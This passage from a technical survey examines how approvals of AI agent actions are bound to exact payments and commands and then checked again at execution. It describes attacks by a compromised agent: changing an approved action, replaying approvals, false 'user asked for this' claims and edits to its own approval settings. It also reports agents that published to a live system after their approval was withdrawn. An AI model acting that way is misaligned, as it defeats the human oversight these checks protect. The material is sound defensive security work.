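The gateway sends the result, c, to the phone as the challenge. The fixed label stops a signature made for another purpose, such as logging in, from counting as an approval. The identifier ties the signature to one pending request. The nonce is used only once, so an old approval cannot be reused. If the reviewer ticks "allow similar", g is the digest of the resulting grant; otherwise it is empty. Nobody can later turn the approval of a single payment into a grant, because that would change g and therefore c.

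When the phone's signature arrives, the gateway recomputes h and c from the descriptor it stored. It accepts the signature only if the phone signed that same challenge.

The small record is in canonical JSON because joining the values together can be ambiguous. If a system wrote the account number and then the amount with nothing between them, account 1207 with amount 4800 would become 12074800, and so would account 120 with amount 74800. Both payments would have the same digest, so an approval for one would also be valid for the other. Yu and colleagues warn that this defeats the binding however strong the hash function is. The attacker doesn't have to find two different inputs with the same hash, because both payments produce the same input.

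Kodathala and colleagues include this ambiguity among their twelve attacks on approvals, with two different combinations of identifier, nonce and digest producing the same signed bytes. Canonical JSON prevents this by naming each value and marking where it begins and ends. A separator such as a comma also works, but only if no value can contain that separator.

Joining values can be safe if there is only one way to split them again. In the Secret-Use Delegation Protocol, which Yu and colleagues designed, the phone signs this value:

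```text
β = H(fixed label ‖ r ‖ H(operation))
```

The symbol ‖ means "followed by", H is a hash function and r is a random value from the gateway. The label never changes and the final hash has a fixed length, so whatever lies between them must be r.

### What each field prevents

Hashing protects only the details in the record. An attacker can change any other detail without affecting the digest or the signature.

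| Field | What could happen without it |
|---|---|
| Action and arguments | An approval to save a transfer as a draft could send it |
| Target | An approval for account 1207 could pay account 9931 |
| Requesting user | An agent working for one employee could use an approval meant for a colleague's request |
| Agent | A compromised agent could run a payment that the reviewer approved for a different agent |
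| Session | Hidden text in a later task could trigger a payment approved during an earlier one |
| Reviewer | One manager's approval could count as another's, or as both of two required approvals |
| Issue time | An auditor couldn't tell whether the reviewer's key was valid when the gateway made the request |
| Expiry | An agent could keep an approval for months and use it after the supplier had cancelled the invoice |
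| Intended recipient | An approval meant for one payment service could also release the payment through another, paying Northfield twice |

Agent Step-Up's descriptor covers most of these. It has no field for the reviewer, whom the gateway identifies by the signing key. Schrock instead puts the reviewer's identifier and the number of approvals the payment needs in the signed record.

The intended recipient is easy to leave out of an approval. Version 10 of Schrock's draft specification for approval records named it in the summary but omitted it from the example record, and a later version corrected this. The draft now requires each service to compare the recipient field with its own configured address, never with an address supplied by whoever presents the approval. Agent Step-Up usually makes the payment itself, so no other service could wrongly accept the approval. In an alternative mode,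 the gateway issues a short-lived token for another service to check, and the token names the service that may accept it.

Schrock's record also contains a digest of the company's policy. If the company raised the number of approvals a payment needed from one to two at noon, an approval given under the morning's policy would no longer be enough.

If a payment needs two approvals, an agent could open two requests for it, get one manager to approve the first and another to approve the second, and present the two signatures as one complete set. Each signature would be genuine, but neither request would have received two approvals. Schrock prevents this by requiring all the signatures for one request to share a random value. The service that relies on the approval, or another component it trusts, issues this value, and the party presenting the signatures can't choose it.

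### Four attempts to misuse one approval

Suppose the agent now requests the genuine payment of EUR 4,800 to account 1207. The gateway issues the request at 10:00 in session s-204, with nonce n₁ and an expiry of 10:10. The digest of the request's descriptor is h₁. The finance manager approves the request straight away.

An attacker who controls the agent then tries to misuse the approval. In the first three rows of the table, nobody has used the approval yet.

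| Attempt | What the gateway finds | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Pay account 9931 at 10:03 | The new descriptor has digest h₂, which differs from h₁ | Gateway refuses |
| Pay account 1207 from session s-205 at 10:04 | The new descriptor has digest h₃, which differs from h₁ | Gateway refuses |
| Pay account 1207 from session s-204 at 10:11 | The digest is h₁ and the signature is valid, but the approval expired at 10:10 | Gateway refuses |
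| Pay account 1207 at 10:02 and again at 10:05 | Both attempts match h₁, but the gateway marked n₁ as used at 10:02 | Gateway pays once and refuses the second attempt |

Cryptographic checks detect the changed account and the changed session, but not the late attempt or the repeat, because in those two cases the signature covers exactly the payment that the agent is requesting. The gateway needs a reliable clock to refuse the late payment and a reliable record of used nonces to refuse the repeat. The attacker can't extend the deadline by rewriting the expiry as 10:20, since the expiry is part of the descriptor and the digest would change.

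The expiry also limits how long the gateway has to remember a nonce. If an administrator restores an old backup at 10:30 and the gateway loses its record of the 10:02 payment, the payment still can't run again because its approval has expired. Kodathala and colleagues found five approval mechanisms in existing agent software whose approvals had no nonce or expiry of their own. An approved action ran a second time when the researchers restored an earlier state of the agent's run.

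In the team's simulations, attackers who changed an action after approval or reused an old approval succeeded every time if the approval covered only the session. Neither attack succeeded against Agent Step-Up.

These guarantees hold only among systems that share a record of used nonces. If two payment services keep separate records, each may accept the same approval once. The July 2026 version of Schrock's draft said that an approval would work at most once "globally". The August version limits that guarantee to systems that share one record, and adds that a saved approval record can't prove that no other system has used the approval.

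### How long an approval should last

The ten minutes in this example must cover both the time the manager takes to notice and read the request and the time the agent takes to collect the answer and resume its task. If the manager comes out of a meeting and approves the request at 10:09, the agent has one minute left. If the approval expires before the agent uses it, the agent has to ask again, and the manager receives a second request for a payment they remember approving, which looks the same as a request from an attacker trying to get paid twice.

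Even if the approval lasted a day, the agent couldn't use it to pay account 9931, or to pay account 1207 twice. But the agent could make the approved payment after the facts had changed, perhaps because Northfield had cancelled the invoice or finance had already paid it by hand. The length of the window should therefore depend on how quickly the facts behind an action can change. An approval to pay a regular supplier might safely last an hour, while an approval to delete the contents of a shared folder should last a few minutes at most.

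In an example from Schrock's draft, the window is 15 minutes. The reviewer signs after about three and a half minutes, and the system records the approval as used 22 seconds later.

Yu and colleagues set two limits. The random value r lasts for minutes, and the reviewer's answer must reach the gateway within that time. The operation has its own expiry, which determines how long it may run after that. For payments, the reverse proportions may be more practical, giving a busy manager an hour to answer and the agent only a minute or two to act. None of these designers measured how window length affects fraud or the reviewers' workload, so a company should treat their figures as starting points.

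### Shared keys and signatures

The phone could protect the challenge with a shared key instead of a passkey. It would compute a message authentication code, a short value that depends on both the challenge and the secret key, and the gateway would recompute the code with the same key and compare the two. The European regulation would allow this, since one-time passwords usually depend on a shared secret too. The code would tie the approval to the payment as tightly as a signature does, but only holders of the key could check it, and any of them, including the gateway, could also create it.

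| | Shared-key code | Public-key signature |
|---|---|---|
| Who can create one | The reviewer's phone, the gateway and anyone else with the key | Only the device with the private key |
| Who can check one | Only those who could also have created it | Anyone with the public key |
| If the reviewer denies approving | The company could have made the code itself | The company can show that the reviewer's key signed |

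Kodathala and colleagues tested this difference with Tamarin. When they replaced the passkey in their model with a shared-key code, only one of the five main guarantees failed. An outsider could no longer be sure that the approval came from the reviewer's device. The agent still couldn't forge an approval, change the action or use an approval twice.

A shared key is therefore enough to protect a company from its own agent if the agent can't read the key. A signature also protects the manager from the company, and helps the company convince a bank, an insurer or a court.

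The same distinction applies to logs. Schrock forbids shared keys anywhere in the chain of evidence that an outsider has to check, because whoever keeps such a log can rewrite it undetected. Agent Step-Up's approval records contain passkey signatures, which an outsider can check, but a shared key protects the log of events around them. An outsider could verify that the manager approved a payment, but would have to trust the gateway's operator that nothing, such as an earlier refusal, had been removed from the log. In Schrock's design, the reviewer's device signs refusals too, and a refused request can't be reopened.

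### The phone signs a challenge it doesn't display

The phone's signing component never displays the challenge, so the manager has to trust the approval page. Displaying the challenge wouldn't help, because it is a hash and a person can't read a payee or an amount from it.

Suppose two requests are waiting, a genuine one for account 1207 and a fraudulent one for account 9931. An attacker who controlled the page could show the card for 1207 while giving the phone the challenge for 9931. The manager would approve, and the phone would sign the payment to 9931. The signature would be valid and every check on the digest, identities, nonce and expiry would succeed, so the gateway would pay 9931.

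Schrock calls this the "gravest risk in this protocol", and the July version of the draft sets out three defences:

- The signing software must draw the display from the same bytes that it hashed.
- For high-value payments, the company's policy must include the display template, so that the policy digest covers it.
- Above a threshold that the company chooses, a second screen must show the amount and payee, using information that doesn't come from the approval service. The bank could send this in a separate message to the manager's phone.

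The European regulation addresses the same weakness. It requires banks to protect the integrity of the information the payer sees and, if the payer uses a multi-purpose device such as a phone, to limit the damage a compromised device could do.

The July version also claims that any difference between what the reviewer saw and what ran can be proved afterwards, because the approval record contains the full action. This claim is too strong, because the record proves what the phone signed, not what its screen showed. If the manager insists that the screen showed account 1207, the record can't confirm or refute this. The August version acknowledges this limit and adds an optional digest of the display to the signed record. In one variant, the signing software also attests to the display with its own key, which the checking party must already trust. The draft says that even this doesn't prove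 that the manager understood the display or that the phone's screen was free of tampering.

### What the formal proofs cover

The Tamarin analysis treats the agent as the attacker, which sees every signature and everything the gateway returns, and can send the gateway any message in any number of sessions. Kodathala and colleagues wrote 53 lemmas, precise statements for Tamarin to prove or refute. The lemmas cover seven models: Agent Step-Up, four weaker designs, a version that never marks an approval as used, and the version with a shared key.

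All 53 lemmas gave the result the team expected, and the full run took about three minutes. The team expected some lemmas to fail, such as those about the weaker designs, and others only confirm that a legitimate action can finish, so the results are not 53 guarantees. Without those completion checks, a model in which nothing ever ran would pass every safety test.

The main guarantees depend on different assumptions:

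| What Tamarin proved about Agent Step-Up | Assumptions needed |
|---|---|
| An action runs only if the reviewer approved that action for that request | Careful reviewer, closed enrolment, honest page |
| An action runs only if the reviewer's device signed its digest for that request | Closed enrolment |
| Each approval leads to at most one execution | None of the three |
| If an outsider accepts a signature, the reviewer's device signed exactly that digest, request and grant | Closed enrolment |
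| If an outsider accepts a signature, the reviewer approved the action | Careful reviewer, closed enrolment, honest page |

A careful reviewer relies on the trusted part of the card, not the agent's explanation, to decide. Closed enrolment means only the holder of the reviewer's device can register the reviewer's first passkey. An honest page shows the card that matches the challenge it sends to the phone.

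The team removed one assumption at a time, leaving the rest of the model unchanged, and Tamarin found an attack each time. If the reviewer is not careful, the agent can get approval with a false description, and if enrolment is not closed, the agent can register its own passkey, as in the cases described earlier. If the page is not honest, it can switch challenges, as in the example of the two waiting requests.

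The guarantees about signatures hold even if the reviewer is careless or the page shows false information. An auditor who holds a valid signature for the payment to 9931 can therefore be confident that the manager's phone signed it, but not that the manager saw that account number. A company that keeps these records should describe them as proof of what a device signed.

Each weaker design failed in a way that matched the part it lacked. When approvals covered a whole session, each still worked only once, but the action that ran could differ from the one the reviewer had approved. When the agent wrote the card, the phone signed the real action, but the reviewer had agreed to a different one.

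Kodathala and colleagues leave nonces and expiry out of their model, explaining that each request's fresh identifier serves the same purpose. This is convincing for nonces, because omitting them only gives the attacker more opportunities and the guarantees still hold. It is less convincing for expiry, because a fresh identifier can stop a payment from running twice but not from running for the first time at 10:11, after the approval has expired. Enforcing expiry depends on the gateway's code, as does every other protection once the design is implemented. The proofs cover only a model of the protocol, not the gateway's roughly 5,600 lines of Python, which the team checks with 410 test functions.

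### Five related designs and their status

Kodathala and colleagues don't claim to have invented this kind of binding, and several other designs tie an approval to an action's details.

| Design | What the approval covers | Reviewer's own signature | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secret-Use Delegation Protocol | One operation, with its expiry and permitted number of uses | Yes | 2026 research design with working reference code |
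| Microsoft's action-bound approval design (ADR 0030) | The whole action | No | Accepted on 11 June 2026 and implemented in a toolkit in public preview |
| OAuth Rich Authorization Requests | Structured details of a requested permission | No | Published in 2023 as RFC 9396 |
| Secure Payment Confirmation | The details of one payment | Yes | Browser payment specification from the web standards body W3C |
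| Authorization receipts draft | One action, its policy, reviewer, recipient and time window | Yes | Individual draft, version 12, expiring on 17 February 2027 |

In the Secret-Use Delegation Protocol, when the reviewer approves an operation with a fingerprint, the phone signs the operation and produces a key that unlocks the stored credential for the bank. Someone who copies the gateway's database can't use the credential, because the database doesn't contain the key. The credential is still briefly exposed in the gateway's memory while the gateway uses it, and Yu and colleagues leave protection against that risk to special hardware.

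Their standard record has fields for the operation, its target, who may carry it out and who may receive a secret, but no separate field for the agent or user that made the request. A company that wants to bind those identities must add them to the operation's details. The extra checks took 0.76 milliseconds per call in the team's tests, which used a simulated passkey device and so excluded the time a person would take. The team proved its security claims by hand, showing that breaking the protocol would require breaking one of its cryptographic components or assumptions. It left machine-checked proofs, such as those from Tamarin, to future work.

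Microsoft's design binds at least as much of the action, and Kodathala and colleagues ran it and confirmed that a changed action fails and that each approval works only once. But it has no signature from the reviewer, and it leaves the approval card and any separate device to the developer who installs it. *ADR* stands for architecture decision record, so "accepted" means the project has adopted the design, not that an outside body has approved it. According to the *Microsoft Agent Governance Toolkit* page of an independent guide to agent software, the toolkit enforces its rules in a layer of Python code, and its documentation recommends running agents in separate containers. An agent that could run code beneath that layer might bypass the approval check.

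Rich Authorization Requests is the most settled of the five for general use, but it serves a different purpose, which is to specify what a piece of software may do. Yu and colleagues object that the software receives the resulting token, so an agent that makes the request itself may be able to reuse the token. Schrock adds that the process leaves no signature by a named person that an outsider could check later. An authorisation server can combine the two approaches by checking a manager's signed approval and then issuing a token tied to it.

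With Secure Payment Confirmation, a browser shows the payment details and the customer approves them with a passkey. Yu and colleagues group it with dynamic linking as the closest earlier approach to their own, but point out that such systems assume a person deals directly with a trusted program such as a browser. A finance manager paying Northfield from their own computer fits that assumption, but an agent operating the browser on the manager's behalf may not. The method also covers only payments, so it can't protect a deletion or an email.

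Schrock's draft has the fullest list of fields, but it is also the least settled. The Internet Engineering Task Force's page for version 11 lists it as an individual document, which anyone can submit, with no publication route assigned. The draft went from version 6 in July to version 12 in August. As of July, the three programs for checking its records all came from one repository, and a second organisation had announced an independent version but not finished it.

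A developer can run all of the draft's required tests against any gateway, even if the company never adopts the format. The tests include an approval presented for a different action, the right action sent to the wrong service, an expired approval, an agent approving its own request, and signatures combined from two separate requests.

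## Checking the approval again when the action runs

The finance manager's phone has signed an approval for EUR 4,800 to account 1207. The signature protects the money only if the program that makes the payment first compares the payment with the signed approval. A program that checks only that the request's status is "approved" might send whatever payment the agent's saved task now contains. If an attacker had changed the account in that task to 9931 after the manager signed, the money would go there, even though the valid signature covers only a payment to account 1207.

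The check therefore belongs in the component that holds the bank credentials. *Guarded Commits* (2026) applies the same rule to agents that merge code into a shared repository. The merge credential has to stay inside an adapter that validates the approval, because an agent with the credential could merge code without approval.

### From approval to payment

Kumar (2026), in *Loopjacking*, sets out a procedure for the moment an approved action runs. Combined with the way Agent Step-Up executes actions, it gives the gateway seven steps:

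1. Rebuild the current action. The gateway works out what would run now, after filling in defaults, resolving file links and unpacking any command inside another command.
2. Compare digests. If the digest of the current action differs from the one the manager's phone signed, the gateway refuses or asks for a new approval.
3. Check that the approval still applies. It must not have expired, and nobody may have withdrawn or used it. It must also belong to this user, agent and session.
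4. Apply the current rules. If the company suspended payments to Northfield at 10:03, an approval from 10:00 doesn't override that.
5. Consume the approval, so that it can't release a second payment.
6. Run the stored action. The gateway makes the payment from its own descriptor, not from the agent's latest message.
7. Log the approved action, the action that ran, the decision and the result.

The comparison is essential when a separate program carries out the action, or when the descriptor points to something that can change, such as a file. It matters less when the gateway runs its own stored copy of the action, because the agent's later messages can't alter that copy. Agent Step-Up still compares the arguments if the agent sends them again, and runs nothing if they differ.

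Some designs also recheck the rules and the company's records. In *Trident* (2026), a monitor checks an approved call against its fixed top-level policy again before the call runs, so a user's approval can't override the policy. *LEANGUARD* ties a user's confirmation to one exact proposal and one version of the records behind it.

The gateway has to check the approval and mark it as used in a single indivisible operation. Suppose the agent requests the same payment twice, a millisecond apart. If the gateway reads the status and updates it in separate steps, it may read "approved" for both requests before either update happens, and the bank pays twice. A database can prevent this by changing the status to "used" only if it is still "approved", so that only one of the two requests succeeds. When Kodathala and colleagues removed this step from their Tamarin model, the single-use guarantee failed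 but the other main guarantees held.

### Why a call identifier or an "approved" flag is not enough

Agent software commonly pauses for approval by saving the whole task, including the pending tool call, and reloads it when the reviewer answers. An "approved" flag on the task doesn't record which call the reviewer approved. Adding a call identifier fixes this, but the call's arguments are still in the saved task, so anyone who can edit the task can change an argument, such as an account number, and keep the same identifier.

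Kumar found that certain versions or configurations of three released agent products could use a person's approval of one action to release a materially different one. Under the paper's rule for preventing this, the complete action at the moment of use must be materially equivalent to what the reviewer saw and approved, and the approval must still be valid for the current user, task and scope.

One of the two kinds of fix that worked in Kumar's tests is to compare the complete action with the approved one just before it runs. OpenClaw, an open-source agent, added such a check in version 2026.2.24. It rejected the mismatched action in all three trials and still ran the legitimate one. Kumar's own check for Agno, a framework for building agents, also worked, but Kumar knew of no official Agno fix as of 10 September 2026.

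The other fix is to stop people who can't approve an action from editing it while it waits. On LangGraph Agent Server, a supported access rule blocked the edit. Kumar considers the comparison more general because a pending task may need to change for legitimate reasons, and the comparison then triggers a new approval.

Saving and reloading a task can be safe. Versions 0.22.0 and 0.22.2 of OpenAI's Agents SDK keep a separate record of the approved call. They rejected a changed copy in all six of Kumar's attempts and ran the unchanged action each time.

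An approval can fail to cover an action even if nothing changes after it is given. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) collects 17 published security advisories for flaws that the makers of OpenClaw, Cursor and Claude Code have fixed. In 12 of them, the approval had never covered what ran, for example because the prompt left out some arguments or the command ran on a different machine. In the other five, the approval survived a later change, such as a rewritten script or a stricter policy. Thirteen of the advisories concern OpenClaw, so they can't show how common the problem is across products. Each fix checks a single fact, usually when the action runs, whereas a digest of the whole action covers all its recorded details together.

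### What binding stopped in the Agent Step-Up tests

Kodathala and colleagues tried four ways to misuse an approval after the simulated reviewer had given it:

- changing the action's arguments
- using the approval a second time
- stretching a grant to cover a new recipient
- pointing a symbolic link at a different file

All four attacks succeeded every time when the approval covered only the session or run, and none succeeded against Agent Step-Up. One-time codes also failed every time to stop attacks that used changed arguments or changed links.

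The team expected these results, so the tests mainly confirm that the gateway's code does what the design requires.

The other designs that tie approvals to actions let the attacker reach a new recipient 20% of the time. They don't offer grants, so the request appeared as an ordinary new card. The team had assumed the same error rate for its perceptual reviewer, so the result doesn't reveal a weakness in the binding.

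### Ten agent runtimes in October 2026

The same team audited ten agent runtimes. It ran a small test program against nine of them, with a stand-in for the language model, and read the released code of the tenth, OpenClaw. CrewAI and AutoGen each have two approval mechanisms, so the results have twelve rows. The team could measure binding in eight of those rows, of which three passed, one passed partly and four failed.

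| Runtime and version | Could someone change the action after approval? | Could one approval run an action twice? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Agents SDK 0.23.1 | No | After restoring earlier state |
| AutoGen 0.7.5, code approval | No | No |
| Model Context Protocol Python SDK 2.3.0 | No | Not applicable |
| Google ADK 2.12.0 | Only by editing the stored session | After restoring earlier state |
| LangGraph 1.2.15 | Yes | After restoring earlier state |
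| Agno 3.1.3 | Yes | After restoring earlier state |
| Pydantic AI 2.56.0 | Yes | After restoring earlier state |
| CrewAI 1.15.27, check before each tool call | Yes, rated low severity | No |

A runtime passed only if it resisted both a party that can resume a paused task and one that can edit the stored task. Google's runtime resisted only the party that can resume a task. In CrewAI, one piece of the developer's own code could change arguments after another piece had approved them.

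The Model Context Protocol toolkit passed because the server keeps the arguments, so nobody on the client's side can change them. But its approval requests can still look identical for two different payments.

The repeated executions in five rows happen because the runtimes store their record of used approvals in the checkpoints they save for resuming a task after a crash. Restoring a checkpoint from before an approval was used erases the record of its use, so the approval works again. A gateway avoids this by keeping its record outside the agent's task. The CrewAI and AutoGen mechanisms avoid it by requiring a new approval for every call.

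A software update can fix one of these problems and leave the other. Kumar had reported changed actions in Agno releases up to 3.0.9. Kodathala and colleagues reproduced that problem in 3.0.9, 3.0.10 and 3.1.3, the latest release they measured. Repeating an approved call ran it twice in the two 3.0 releases but only once in 3.1.3, where running it again required restoring earlier state.

The audit covers each runtime's default behavior. Developers can close several of these gaps by storing approvals with a nonce and letting only a trusted service resume a paused task.

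### When the facts change but the action does not

Suppose the agent requests exactly the payment the manager approved, but the manager withdrew the approval a moment earlier because Northfield had cancelled the invoice. The digest still matches, but a gateway that checks for withdrawals will normally catch this. However, the manager might withdraw the approval between the check and the payment. Security engineers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use problem.

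Checking the approval closer to the action shortens the gap between them but does not close it. Santos-Grueiro proposes commit-time authorization, in which a service checks the approval and makes the change in one indivisible operation. For a payment, the service would lock the relevant records, confirm that the approval and the facts behind it were still current, record the payment and release the lock. A withdrawal of the approval could then take effect before the check, which would stop the payment, or after the payment, but not between the two.

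Santos-Grueiro compared the two approaches on three small test services, using 12 unauthorised changes and 12 authorised ones. Rechecking the resource before each change let through nine of the 12 unauthorised changes, including all three in which somebody withdrew authority after the check. The indivisible check stopped all 12. Both approaches allowed every authorised change.

Telling the agent about a withdrawal helps if the notice arrives in time. In another experiment, an approval or a fact it depended on changed partway through a task. GPT-5.6 Sol completed an unauthorised change in 25 of 36 runs without notice and in one of 36 with it. But an agent can't react after its last step. LangChain's approval feature runs a call as soon as the reviewer answers, without checking whether anything has changed. When Santos-Grueiro altered the facts at that point, all 28 pending changes from five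 models went through. In matched runs, an adapter that rechecked the approval just before each tool ran refused all 28.

Measures that keep the check separate from the change may achieve little. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026) describes an earlier study, *Mind the Gap*, in which rewritten prompts, monitoring and merged tool calls together reduced the share of runs with a time-of-check problem from 12% to 8%.

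A lock works when one service stores both the approvals and the payments. If the approvals are in a separate system, that system can issue a reservation, a short-lived permission for one exact action that the payment service uses up as it pays. However, a reservation stays valid until it expires, even if the manager withdraws the approval. It can expire very quickly, since on two cloud machines, with sixteen workers changing separate records, all the requests finished within a 300-millisecond window.

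The service also has to check that the facts it relies on belong to the same approval. Suppose one manager approved the Northfield payment when the supplier's record was at version 7. The record then changed to version 8, and another manager approved the payment on that basis but later withdrew the approval. A program that checks separately whether any approval is live and whether any approval refers to version 8 finds both true, although no valid approval covers the payment. Santos-Grueiro's checker prevents this by requiring one approval to satisfy every condition. The error appears only in cases built for the tests, so nobody knows how often it happens in practice.

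Strict checks can also block legitimate work. If an approval depends on the whole supplier record, correcting Northfield's phone number would invalidate the approval. In the tests, a change to a field the agent had never read led to three or four refusals for each model. In a related test, tying approvals only to the relevant facts allowed nine harmless changes that a broader check refused.

An agent can continue its task after a refusal. In a coding experiment, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 prepared software fixes, and their approval to publish to the live system was withdrawn without notice. When the publishing service checked approvals, none of the 12 runs changed the live system, and in 11 of them the agent published to a separately approved test system, as its instructions allowed. When the service checked only the state of the code, all 12 runs published to the live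 system. The published code passed its tests, so an evaluation that measured only task success would have missed that the agents published without approval.

Santos-Grueiro used Lean to prove that the design applies no change without a valid approval. The proof assumes that every change goes through the protected service and that the company's policy lists every fact that matters. For example, the service will pay a cancelled invoice if the policy doesn't mention cancellation.

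### When the bank's answer gets lost

A payment can also go wrong after every check has passed. Suppose the connection drops after the bank receives the instruction but before the bank replies. If the gateway sends the payment again, Northfield may be paid twice, receiving EUR 9,600 in total. If the gateway reports a failure and the manager approves a replacement, both payments may arrive.

*AID-Guard* (Tong, Dai and Guo, 2026) treats the approval as still in use until the outcome is known. Its gateway first asks the provider (here, the bank) what happened. If the payment went through, the gateway records that and stops. It allows a replacement only once the provider has confirmed that the payment did not happen and has blocked the original from going through late. LEANGUARD similarly records a reservation before a tool runs, which prevents a single-use action from repeating while its outcome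 is unknown.

AID-Guard also checks the exact request again at the moment of payment and has the provider enforce any condition that depends on the provider's records. For example, if an approval to edit a document holds only for version 12, the provider makes the edit only if the document is still at that version, so the gateway doesn't have to rely on what it read earlier.

This recovery works only if the provider can detect a repeated request, report the final outcome, and keep that record for long enough. Providers usually detect repeats through an idempotency key, a label that makes them return the original result instead of acting again. Resend, an email service, keeps its keys for 24 hours. If a provider lacks these features, AID-Guard neither retries nor issues a replacement, and somebody has to find out what happened. For a bank transfer, finance might check the account statement.

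Tong and colleagues tested the design with Resend and with the test mode of Stripe, a payment company. All 210 of the main Stripe trials ended as planned. They found no duplicates in further trials where they cancelled and replaced requests, sent confirmations and cancellations at the same time, and crashed the gateway between steps.

They also added AID-Guard to agents that were either unprotected or protected by one of three defences that act earlier. They tried 20 attacks on actions that had passed the earlier checks. Without AID-Guard, 12 caused an unauthorised effect, four caused a duplicate, and the provider rejected the remaining four. AID-Guard blocked all 20 and allowed all eight legitimate actions.

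AID-Guard's prototype slowed a normal action from a median of 2.9 seconds to 6.8 seconds, and recovering from a lost response took about ten seconds on average. These delays would hardly matter for an invoice, but they would for an agent that makes hundreds of small changes. Most of the delay comes from repeated checks and from saving each step to disk, which Tong and colleagues had not optimised. Santos-Grueiro's prototype, which checks approvals without AID-Guard's recovery steps, took about 50 milliseconds for its complete path.

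### Effects that the approved command never names

All these checks compare the action with its record, so they can't help if the record is accurate but leaves out something the action does. *Approval Laundering* (Wang, 2026) measured this in Claude Code, without any prompt injection or malicious model.

In one scenario, a developer has approved one exact command for making a commit, which saves a set of changes to a project's history. The project has a commit hook, a small program that runs automatically with each commit. This hook adds every changed file, including private notes the developer didn't mean to include. In nine of 20 runs (45%, 95% interval 26–66%), the agent made a commit that included the notes. In eight of those nine, it ran exactly the approved command.

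Most of the other runs avoided the problem by accident. In ten of them, the agent tried a narrower command that named only the file it had edited, and Claude Code refused it because it didn't match the approved text. The 45% therefore depends on how the agent phrased its command and on a hook that Wang had planted, and it isn't an estimate of how often this happens in ordinary projects.

Wang then built a keyed token that ties an approval to seven fields: the person, agent, session, tool, arguments, scope and expiry. Wang tested it by working out which of the recorded tool calls from 118 runs the token check would have refused.

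| Failure class | What happened in the test | Without the token | With the token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delegation | A second agent used the main agent's approval | 95% | 0% |
| Temporal | A session used an approval from an earlier one | 100% | 0% |
| Scope | An approved test command read a file outside its stated scope | 100% | 100% |
| Argument | The commit hook added the private notes | 45% | 40% |
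| Tool | The agent tried a tool that nobody had approved | 0% | 0% |
| Semantic | The agent's description left out the file its command touched | 10% | 10% |

The token removed the delegation failures because the agent differed from the one in the approval, and the temporal failures because the session differed. In the scope and argument cases, every field matched the approval, but the approved command started another program that did the damage. The small drop in the argument row comes from one run in which the token's exact matching blocked a harmless second command that the agent had added.

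Claude Code's own rules already blocked the unapproved tool. But in a separate test, a different program with the same name as an approved one ran in its place in all 20 runs. Wang did not test the token in that case but expects it to fail too, because the tool call contains only the program's name.

The token check refused every attempt in six live runs, three for delegation failures and three for temporal failures, as it had in the replay. The temporal result is weaker because Wang used an invented identifier for the earlier session instead of recording a real one. The prototype also stored its secret key in a file that the agent's user account could read, so a hostile agent might have found the key and made its own tokens.

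Agent Step-Up has the same limit for this kind of command, since its descriptor contains the command's arguments but not the hook. Checking for changes at commit time wouldn't help either, because the hook was already there when the developer approved the command. Wang concludes that the software would have to examine hooks and scripts before asking for approval. Weng's analyser does part of this when it reads local scripts, and Wu and colleagues' system, Caper, does it by running the command in a container and reporting the effects.

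### What a sandbox adds

A sandbox, a confined environment for running programs, limits the damage from effects that nobody predicted. It applies to every program that a command starts, even one not named in the approval. According to Wu and colleagues, the sandbox in OpenAI's Codex blocks network access by default, and Claude Code's allows only approved domains. If a hook tried to send the private notes to an unknown server, either sandbox would stop it.

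When Caper's container blocks a connection, the report includes the destination, the program responsible and the files that program had already read. A reviewer can therefore see that a build command read a password file and then tried to contact an outside server, even though nothing left the container.

A sandbox wouldn't have kept the notes out of the commit, because the agent was allowed to change files in that project. The notes would become a serious problem when the agent published the commit. A company can therefore require a separate approval for publishing and tie it to the finished commit rather than to the command that created it. Git, the usual tool for tracking code changes, identifies each commit by a hash that covers its contents, so an approval for one commit wouldn't be valid for another.

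For merges, *Guarded Commits* also ties the approval to the evidence the reviewer saw, the version of the policy and the steps the workflow followed. GitHub's existing approval rules depend on the state of the changes but not on those details. With either approach, the reviewer still has to notice the notes in the list of files.

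## Deciding which actions need approval and how often to ask

A signed approval protects a payment only if the gateway requires one. If the company's rules allow the payment to account 9931 without approval, the finance manager never sees an approval card. Asking too often is also dangerous, because a manager who receives fifty cards a day will probably stop reading them.

### Keeping the decision away from the agent

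Sharma and Shah (2026), in *Agent Operating Systems (AOS)*, separate the part of an agent system that reasons from the parts that apply policy and carry out actions. They treat the model's reasoning as untrusted for policy decisions, so its output is only a proposal, and the policy part refuses anything ambiguous by default. The policy part should also decide whether to ask for approval, because a compromised agent would not ask.

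In *Takedown*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025) found a coding agent that relied on its own model to flag which commands needed approval, so injected text could influence those flags.

An agent's claim that "the user asked for this" is no more reliable than its reason codes. In tests by Kodathala and colleagues, one such false claim let a memory change skip approval in all nine approval modes, including the full Agent Step-Up design. As with reason codes, the gateway can use what the agent says about where an action came from to add an approval request, but never to remove one.

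A gateway can give more weight to the user's input if it receives that input directly, but it may not know who wrote it. *Ajar* (2026) tested Claude Code's auto mode, in which a model reviews actions in place of the user. Auto mode allowed every call presented when the instruction to make the call was in the user's own input. That is reasonable if the user wrote the instruction, but people also paste in text they didn't write, such as emails and error messages.

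Every consequential action must also go through the gateway. One agent that Lee and colleagues studied let add-on software decide whether its own tools needed approval. Of the ten most-installed add-ons that offered tools, seven didn't request approval. One of them searched the web without requesting it, although the agent's built-in tool for fetching web pages always did. A gateway avoids this by classifying each tool itself and requesting approval for any tool it doesn't recognise.

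The same agent kept its approval settings in the project folder, where it could edit them, so a single unapproved edit could switch off approval for every later action.

Several products now protect these settings. For Copilot sessions in the code editor VS Code, Microsoft's *Manage approvals and permissions* tells users to put command-approval rules in their personal settings, not the project's. Anthropic's reviewing model has a rule against letting the agent change its own permissions. Since June 2026, company administrators have been able to stop Copilot's command-line tool and VS Code from skipping approval prompts, according to GitHub's *Enterprise-managed settings now support bypass permission controls* (2026).

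The coding editor Cursor protects its sensitive configuration files from commands that run in its sandbox. But Cursor's *Run Modes* suggests that users ask the agent to edit the file containing the reviewing model's instructions on what to allow. This is convenient, but it gives the agent a legitimate reason to write to a file that governs its own approvals. A company can avoid the problem by defining the rules centrally, which makes Cursor ignore the user's and the project's files.

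Users can also change their settings by accident when they approve a command. A reply in the Cursor forum thread *Cursor Settings > Agents > Run Mode* explains why this kept happening to one user. The approval card for a single command included a ticked box that turned on model review, so anyone who approved the command without unticking the box also changed how Cursor would handle later commands. A change to these settings should have its own approval request.

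### Triggers the gateway can check

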